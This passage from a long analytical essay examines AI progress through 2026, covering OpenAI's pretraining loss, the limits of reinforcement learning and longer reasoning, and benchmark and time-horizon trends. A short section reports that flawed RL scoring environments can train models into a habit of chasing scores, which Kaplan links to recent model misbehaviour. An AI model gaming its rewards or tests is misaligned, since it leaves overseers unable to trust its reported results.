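Testing on code may also matter. If OpenAI put more code into its training data as coding agents became an important business, its models would improve faster at predicting code than at predicting other text. The bend would then be real but would exaggerate the general improvement. Losses on several kinds of text would settle this, but OpenAI has published only one series.

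Scores on capability tests offer a partial check. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss breaks its earlier trend, but the ECI and a second capability index do not. METR suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, but it presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had gone through less review than its usual reports. The hypothesis would fit the years before 2026, when models got much better at long reasoning and their capability scores rose without lower loss contributing. It would also mean that a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is no reason to expect a sevenfold change in the growth of ability.

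Results in mathematics are evidence that the lower loss mattered. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI then got answers to long-standing questions one after another. The new model may also have had better reinforcement learning, so the answers can't be credited to pretraining alone, but a measurement error can't explain them.

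### Why the loss fell in 2026

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this should be the default view and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many in the industry also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years.

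gw suggests, without claiming to know, that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing capacity it had been unable to use before. The timing is plausible, since about five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

The table uses the scaling formula, with the same exponent as before, to roughly estimate how many times as much effective computation it would take to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.80. The estimate depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test code, which nobody knows. The highest irreducible loss in the table, 0.68, is the bottom of the range that Pachocki expects OpenAI's models to enter.

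| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective computation needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 times as much |
| 0.60 | 14 times as much |
| 0.68 | 50 times as much |

Gundlach and colleagues assume that the largest developers' effective computation grows about 14-fold a year, or nearly 200-fold over two years. Catching up after missing two years of such growth could account for the whole fall, even in the table's hardest case, so no new kind of progress is needed to explain the bend. This does not prove gw right, since OpenAI has not published the size of its runs and the exponent may differ for code.

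OpenAI gives a similar explanation in a footnote summarised by Free Press Journal. The company attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. It adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki expects a larger effect later, and thinks AI research could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

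Others give AI more credit. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz discusses the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI's help probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic had some key findings removed from the public version, so outsiders cannot fully check that judgement.

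The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues instead that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and each company sped up only once. This dispute is about Anthropic's ability scores, so it bears only indirectly on OpenAI's pretraining loss.

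More direct evidence on AI's contribution is mixed. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August 2026 since its records began in January 2025. Use of Codex, its coding agent, rose too, but OpenAI's computing capacity also grew a great deal, and that alone would allow more experiments.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a similar effect in public records of seven optimisation problems. One of them, nanoGPT, is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which makes it a miniature version of pretraining research. Language models had contributed to the nanoGPT record and to an image-recognition record, but none of the seven showed a clear acceleration. Companies may be getting more from AI in private, with better models and far more computation, but a strong general boost to pretraining research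 would probably show up at least slightly in nanoGPT.

The timing also makes AI less likely to have been the main cause of the first drop. If a large run takes three or four months, OpenAI must have settled the design of its early 2026 models in 2025, when its agents were considerably weaker. AI could have contributed much more to the models of late 2026.

### How much came from better data?

Patel and Han tried to separate the gains from better model recipes from the gains from better training text, which a loss curve combines. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe (that year's network design and training settings) and a public collection of training text. They then trained models with many combinations of recipes and text from different years, at several computing budgets of up to $10^{19}$ operations.

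They could not compare the models by loss, because a model has an advantage on test text that resembles its training data. Instead they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They repeated runs with different random starting points because these scores are noisier than loss.

At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as a 12.0-fold increase in computation, and six years of improvements in models the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. Patel and Han express this as 3.24 times more gain from data. Because the two factors multiply, it is fairer to compare their logarithms, and on that basis data accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The gains were mostly independent of each other, and adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they made training about 44 times more efficient, or a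 little under 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues assumed 2.8-fold a year for better methods.

The data changed a lot. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A 2025 collection such as UltraFineWeb starts from scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model. That kind of filtering may favour text that resembles exam questions, in which case a multiple-choice test would overstate the quality of the data.

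The largest budget in the experiment was also ten million times smaller than a run of $10^{26}$ operations. Patel and Han expect careful text selection to matter less in large models, which can learn from mediocre text as well as good. Strict filtering can even make a model worse at that scale, because it leaves so little text that the developer must repeat it dozens of times.

The experiment probably undervalues work on models for another reason. Much of that work was meant to make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, and small runs hardly benefit from it. OpenAI's difficulties before 2026 may have been of this kind. If so, solving them would greatly improve frontier models but barely improve models trained with $10^{19}$ operations.

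So the result cannot show how much of OpenAI's 2026 improvement came from data. But it helps explain how pretraining could keep improving while the internet grew much more slowly than computing budgets, since developers were getting more out of each page. Improving the data may also suit automation. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that an automated researcher could test changes to the data by training small models on different versions and comparing them.

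### Which part of the plateau claim was right?

The people who reported a plateau in November 2024 described OpenAI's pretraining accurately, two years before anyone outside the company could check. GPT-5.2 was a far better product than GPT-4, but hardly any of the improvement came from better next-token prediction. Although the tokenizer problem leaves some doubt about how flat the curve was, pretraining did not improve rapidly in those years.

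The inference that pretraining had reached a limit was wrong. GPT-4.5 had already shown that a larger training run still lowered the loss, though at a price few customers would pay. In 2026 OpenAI used the same basic method to cut the loss by more in less than a year than it had in the three years after GPT-4. The broader prediction that models would stop improving overall had already failed, because reasoning models made large gains while the loss was flat. Sutskever's position holds up better than the headlines it produced, since he had also told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

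Progress in 2026 does not refute the argument that training data will run short, because the window Villalobos and colleagues projected runs until 2032. Developers can postpone the shortage by filtering better, repeating text, or training on synthetic text written by other models. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text. If it adds little, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so far. They say they have no particular reason to think this will happen.

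## How much further can reinforcement learning and longer reasoning go?

OpenAI's models improved quickly in 2024 and 2025 while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning. RL is a one-time training cost, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every problem a model works on. Both have diminishing returns, and researchers disagree about how soon spending more on either will stop being worthwhile.

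### How RL raises ability without lowering loss

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training step, in which a model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 mathematics problems and is rewarded for the correct ones. Suppose a right solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions to a problem are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training program then makes the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong solutions less likely, roughly in proportion to these differences. Nobody grades the individual steps of a solution, but if the model succeeds more often when it double-checks its arithmetic, double-checking becomes more common.

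If all 16 solutions earn the same reward, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, while a model that solves it one time in a thousand has a chance of under 2%. RL therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally. OpenAI describes RL as a way to draw out abilities latent in the pretrained model. GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning well, and OpenAI built its reasoning models by strengthening that ability.

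None of this lowers the pretraining loss, because companies measure that loss before RL. This is how o3 could score 22 points above GPT-4o with nearly the same loss in Kaplan's comparison, and 12 points above GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss. Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. OpenAI wants companies to base shared safety limits partly on loss, but according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), it lists as one of the measure's weaknesses that reasoning raises ability without lowering perplexity.

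The scores come from an in-house index made by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the public ones. However, Epoch AI's own scores for o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 are close to Anthropic's.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网 on Kaplan's article, gives the figures below. The losses are on a different scale from OpenAI's.

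| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

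Most of the gain among the three Sonnets came with Claude 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. By 2026 the prediction loss of Anthropic's models was also falling, which makes it harder to say what raised their scores. But Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 4.7 points with nearly the same loss, and Opus 5.5 outscored an internal model that predicted text better.

### What one more step of reasoning costs

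A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, and each intermediate result it writes down becomes part of the text it reads next. A longer answer therefore lets the model carry out more steps in sequence, detect a mistake or try another approach. The extra tokens can instead go to repeated attempts, where the model starts over each time and a program picks one of the answers. This works well if a test can recognise a correct solution, as with much software. If the program can only pick the most common answer, extra attempts don't help on a problem where the model usually makes the same mistake.

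Kaplan's comparison does not separate the effect of RL from the effect of longer reasoning, but Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) does so for the first reasoning models. RL noticeably improved results even at the same length of reasoning, but the larger improvement came from enabling the models to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. Ord roughly estimates that RL added only about 1% to the cost of training, while the longer reasoning needed for the best results multiplied the cost of running the model by 30.

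The gain from longer reasoning is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. In the chart OpenAI published with o1, using 100 times as much reasoning raised the score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. Ord finds similar slopes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, though some model and benchmark combinations level off earlier.

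To see what this means for cost, suppose that 1,000 tokens per problem give a score of 20%. Then the score with $T$ tokens is

$$S(T) = 20 + 30\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{T}{1000}\right).$$

At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, the costs are:

| Tokens per problem | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | $0.04 |
| 10,000 | 50% | $0.40 |
| 100,000 | 80% | $4.00 |

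The first 30 points cost an extra 36 cents, and the next 30 cost $3.60. Ten more points would take about 215,000 tokens and add $4.62, more than the previous 60 points combined. The formula must fail soon after that, because no score can exceed 100%.

The gains are probably logarithmic because problems differ enormously in how much work they need. If some take hundreds of tokens, others thousands and others hundreds of thousands, with about as many problems in each range, then every tenfold increase in the token budget makes a similar number of new problems solvable. The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts, since a problem the model solves once in 100 tries needs about ten times as many attempts as one it solves once in ten.

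The curve can also shift, because a newer model may do more with the same number of tokens. On Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. This fits METR's suggestion that models differ in how well they use extra tokens. As Techkoll notes, the capability indexes let models vary how many tokens they use, so a model that uses extra tokens well would score higher.

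### Where RL curves level off

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study the returns to RL, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed on mathematics problems kept out of training, with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

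Here $C$ is the computation spent on RL, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is its upper limit. The pass rate is halfway between $R_0$ and $A$ when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $B$ makes the rise steeper.

Khatri and colleagues estimated $A$ at 0.61 for their best recipe, ScaleRL. Suppose the pass rate starts at 0.25 and $B$ is 2, which is close to one of their estimates. The pass rate is then 0.43 at $C_{\text{mid}}$. Doubling the computation raises it to 0.54, a second doubling to 0.59, and a third to 0.60. Because the pass rate can't exceed $A$, about 39% of attempts will still fail however long training continues.

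To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended the curve to 100,000. The actual results closely matched the prediction.

But $A$ applies to one model, one set of training problems and one training recipe, and changing any of these can move it. The clearest example was a rounding problem. One program generates the solutions and another adjusts the parameters, and small numerical differences made them compute different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated limit from 0.52 to 0.61. Extrapolating the earlier curve would have given too low a limit for RL because of a software fault.

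Allowing longer answers also raised the limit. With room for about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the model learned more slowly at first but performed better in the end. Larger batches, which use more problems for each update, had the same effect. Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout also had a much higher limit than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL computation.

Other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its limit. When one program kept generating solutions while another updated the parameters, the chips spent less time idle and the model approached almost the same limit sooner. Different ways of scaling the rewards made little difference to either the speed or the limit.

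The line between choices that raise the limit and choices that mostly affect efficiency is blurred. After combining their improvements, Khatri and colleagues removed them one at a time, and most removals hardly changed the limit. Even the arithmetic fix made little difference to the small model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped Llama 4 Scout. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists precision and the exact training objective among the choices that mostly affect efficiency. It lists the training data, the quality of the checker, the context available to the model and the model's architecture among those that can raise the limit.

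The limit is also hard to estimate before a run reaches it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that only very long runs can identify it reliably. Suppose we compare the curve in the example above with a second curve that has a limit of 0.97 and a midpoint 1.4 times as far along. Halfway to the first curve's midpoint, the first gives a pass rate of 32.2% and the second gives 33.1%. A researcher who stopped there could hardly tell them apart, although the first model would eventually still fail more than a third of the time and the second would solve nearly everything. Khatri and colleagues put the error in $A$ at about ±0.02, but that figure comes from three repetitions of one long run, so it covers chance variation and not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

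*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a straight line against the logarithm of computation, with no plateau, also fits the data very well. The plateau usually appears only far beyond the length of most training runs. Extrapolations up to twice the computation were highly reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. These results support short-range forecasts like those of Khatri and colleagues, but leave the position of any ceiling much less certain.

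*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size grows as a power law of the computation available for RL. A developer with a growing budget may therefore never reach one model's plateau, because it can move to a larger model with a higher limit before the smaller model's curve flattens.

### Ord's argument that RL is expensive

RL can stop being worth its cost long before it stops improving scores. Ord's argument for this starts from OpenAI's o1 charts, where 100 times as much RL computation raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL. This fits fairly well with a later chart, published with o3, in which 10,000 times as much RL raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

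On this evidence, ten times as much RL training improves a model about as much as three times as many reasoning tokens. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining computation of the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that an already trained model would need about 1,000 times as much inference to match the gain from such a step. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, Ord estimates that matching one GPT generation would take about a million times as much RL training.

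The first million-fold increase was affordable because RL began as a tiny part of training. If pretraining costs 100 units, RL can grow from 1 unit to 10 while the total rises only from 101 to 110. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. A chart from Elon Musk's xAI suggested its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the preprint version of his essay, concludes that most later gains from reasoning models will require far more reasoning tokens and therefore higher running costs.

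Ord attributes much of the inefficiency of reinforcement learning (RL) to how little the model learns from each attempt. Pretraining provides a correct answer for every token, while RL may provide only a single signal of success or failure after thousands of tokens. He estimates that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

The poor slope may also be partly due to answers getting longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart. The slope might then improve once answers stop getting longer, so extending Ord's rate over several more tenfold increases in computation would be risky.

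More RL can make financial sense even when it is expensive, because it reduces inference costs. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training, half of it on RL, and $10 billion on serving reasoning models. Ten times as much RL would cost an extra $4.5 billion. At Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference, the company could then provide the same quality with a third of the tokens, saving about $6.7 billion. Another tenfold increase would cost a further $45 billion and save only $2.2 billion more. With these illustrative figures, Ord's guess of about one more large step looks reasonable, though a company with much higher serving costs could go further.

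The million-fold estimate is the weakest part of the argument. It combines a slope from one mathematics benchmark with a separate, rough exchange rate between inference and pretraining, and it covers only extra RL on an otherwise unchanged model. Developers can also improve the pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that pretraining loss predicted a model's score after extensive RL more closely than its score before RL. A better pretrained model should therefore gain more from the same RL budget.

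### RL after 2025

Models kept improving after Ord's essay appeared in October 2025. On Anthropic's index, the score of OpenAI's best released model rose from 149 for o3 to 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply over the same period, so the rise does not show that RL had become more efficient. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is clearer evidence that training after pretraining was still improving models in mid-2026, although it is only one pair of models, and Anthropic may have changed other things between them.

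Computation explains less of the progress than Ord's calculation might suggest. He estimated that pretraining models from o3's generation took around $10^{25}$ operations each. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times that amount, including some that were the most capable available when they came out. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's view that better methods account for most of the recent gains, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than $10^{26}$ operations in one training run. Kaplan adds that research as a whole still needs enormous computing capacity for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

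*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic, observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is some evidence against an imminent ceiling, but Anthropic kept parts of the study, including the analysis of bottlenecks, out of the public version.

A shortage of good tasks may limit reinforcement learning (RL) more than a shortage of computation. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, each with tasks and a way to score them. If a scoring program accepts a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely, and longer training makes the problem worse. Kaplan warns that intense RL can turn even one such flaw into a habit of chasing scores, and links some recent misbehaviour by models to faulty environments.

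Gains on the training tasks also don't always carry over to other work. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, the pass rate kept rising on unseen problems from the training collection while scores on other benchmarks stagnated. Larger batches avoided this, and joint training on mathematics and code produced steady gains in both. But a program can check answers in those subjects, and the experiments don't show how well RL would work for tasks such as legal advice or management, where judging an attempt reliably may take months and cost far more than the attempt itself.

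## How fast has the quality of output improved?

The best models have improved quickly since 2023, and even faster since 2024, on benchmarks that a program can score. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for agents doing the companies' own research. These rates imply much lower ability than the benchmarks do, and the length of tasks that agents reliably complete at OpenAI has grown slowly.

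### The acceleration in Epoch AI's index

In Epoch AI's best fit, the record ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 8, 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date, trying 5,000 dates to find the best one.

Epoch AI repeated the fit on randomly resampled data to see how much the result depended on particular models. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The data therefore support an acceleration fairly well, but its size and timing remain uncertain. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

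The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, just after that range of dates ends, but they could still be the cause. A fit made of two connected lines can't show a sudden jump, so it bends before the jump instead. With these slopes, a three-point jump in September would put the bend in April. In Epoch AI's newer scores, the reasoning model o1-mini is four points above the best non-reasoning model of September 2024.

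The newer analysis fits a separate trend line for reasoning models. Their highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It reached 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The 90% interval for that score, 159.3 to 165.8, is as wide as more than five months of progress at that pace, so a pause of a few months would be hard to tell from noise. Epoch AI also compared several curve shapes on four measures of ability. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but too many curves fitted well for Epoch AI to settle on a growth rate.

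The companies' own figures are higher. OpenAI's in-house version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, which is consistent with METR's estimate that the company's pace had doubled.

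The evidence for this second acceleration is harder to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up with Claude Mythos. The case for a faster trend depends on unreleased models and evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

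### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It measures how hard a task is and not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays contractors with about five years' experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that can be written as

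$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes two-hour tasks half the time and half-hour tasks 80% of the time, but reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person 73 seconds or less.

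The first five estimates below come from METR's January 2026 revision. The last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
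| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 2026 revision gives about the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimated annual growth therefore depends heavily on the starting date, at 3.6-fold for the whole period, 7-fold since 2023 and 17-fold since 2024.

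The ECI agrees best with the middle rate. Forecasters use a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so the ECI's rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 130 days. This is more a consistency check than separate evidence, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the tasks could barely set an upper limit on its score. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

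### How far the time horizon can be trusted

The estimated growth rate is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in how long people take to do the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors did the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

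The same tenfold increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration of those years may come from measuring ability in human time. That can't explain the later growth, which began past the easy stretch. Lee puts o1, from December 2024, at 40 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached eight times that length 11 months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

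Another worry is that the result depends on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 scored. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises with published descriptions, so a company could train its models on similar ones. OpenAI has said that it targets such skills. Models could then improve faster on METR's tasks than at other work.

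Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to show much about how models would perform in jobs. The tasks involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In January 2026, METR reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even so, METR found similar exponential growth in other domains. If horizons double every 131 days, a gap of 40 to 100 times is a delay of about two years or a little more.

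The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that reliability has always been the main weakness of these systems. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was only four hours. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

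In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work needed judgement. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

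### Tests that run out

The ARC-AGI tests were hard for models but manageable for people, and models' low scores on them did not last. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver has to infer the rule behind an abstract puzzle from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

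ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with interactive environments, and the solver has to learn how each one works by acting in it. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

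Both setups show very fast progress. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, which describes an earlier run with an adapted setup, says the adaptation changes two settings to match real use better and does not target the test. The adapted setup's higher score is therefore a reasonable guide to what a customer can get, but the standard setup is fairer for comparing companies.

The same post shows that models can keep improving after their scores on a test level off near 100%. From GPT-5.6 Sol in July to GPT-6 Astra in September, the ARC-AGI-2 score rose only 2.5 points, from 92.5% to 95.0%, while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. The adapted setup may account for part of the ARC-AGI-3 jump, but the small gain on the older test clearly did not mean that OpenAI's models had stopped improving. A test's practical ceiling may also be below 100%. If 4% of a test's official answers were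 wrong, a perfect model would score about 96%.

Faster progress also means that models reach the top of a test's scale sooner. On the curve that links the ECI to the original ARC-AGI, scores rise from 5% to 95% over about 29 ECI points. That gain would have taken three and a half years at the pace before April 2024, but takes about two years at the faster pace of 14 points a year.

Index makers respond by adding harder tests, which leaves room for higher scores but makes them hard to compare with earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but scores 57 on the current version. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, cut that of one GPT-4 version by 57%, and shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

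The ECI handles the replacement of old tests better because it estimates each test's difficulty together with each model's ability. Scores from models evaluated on both an old test and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old test saturates.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in actual research. It uses data that OpenAI and Google released in autumn 2026 on tasks their researchers gave to agents. The agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from ECI scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times for OpenAI.

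Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes contractors who are new to it. An expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR calls ten hours long might take an OpenAI researcher one hour. But even a tenfold correction leaves the benchmark estimates three to four times too high. Some of the remaining gap could come from the conversion from ECI to hours, which extends METR's trend beyond the tasks METR could measure well.

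More importantly, Naam claims that the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly inside OpenAI from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If so, performance on real work is falling further behind benchmark performance rather than following it at a fixed delay.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November report behind some of these figures, gives success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. As a rough check, the table applies METR's curve to these rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

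| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

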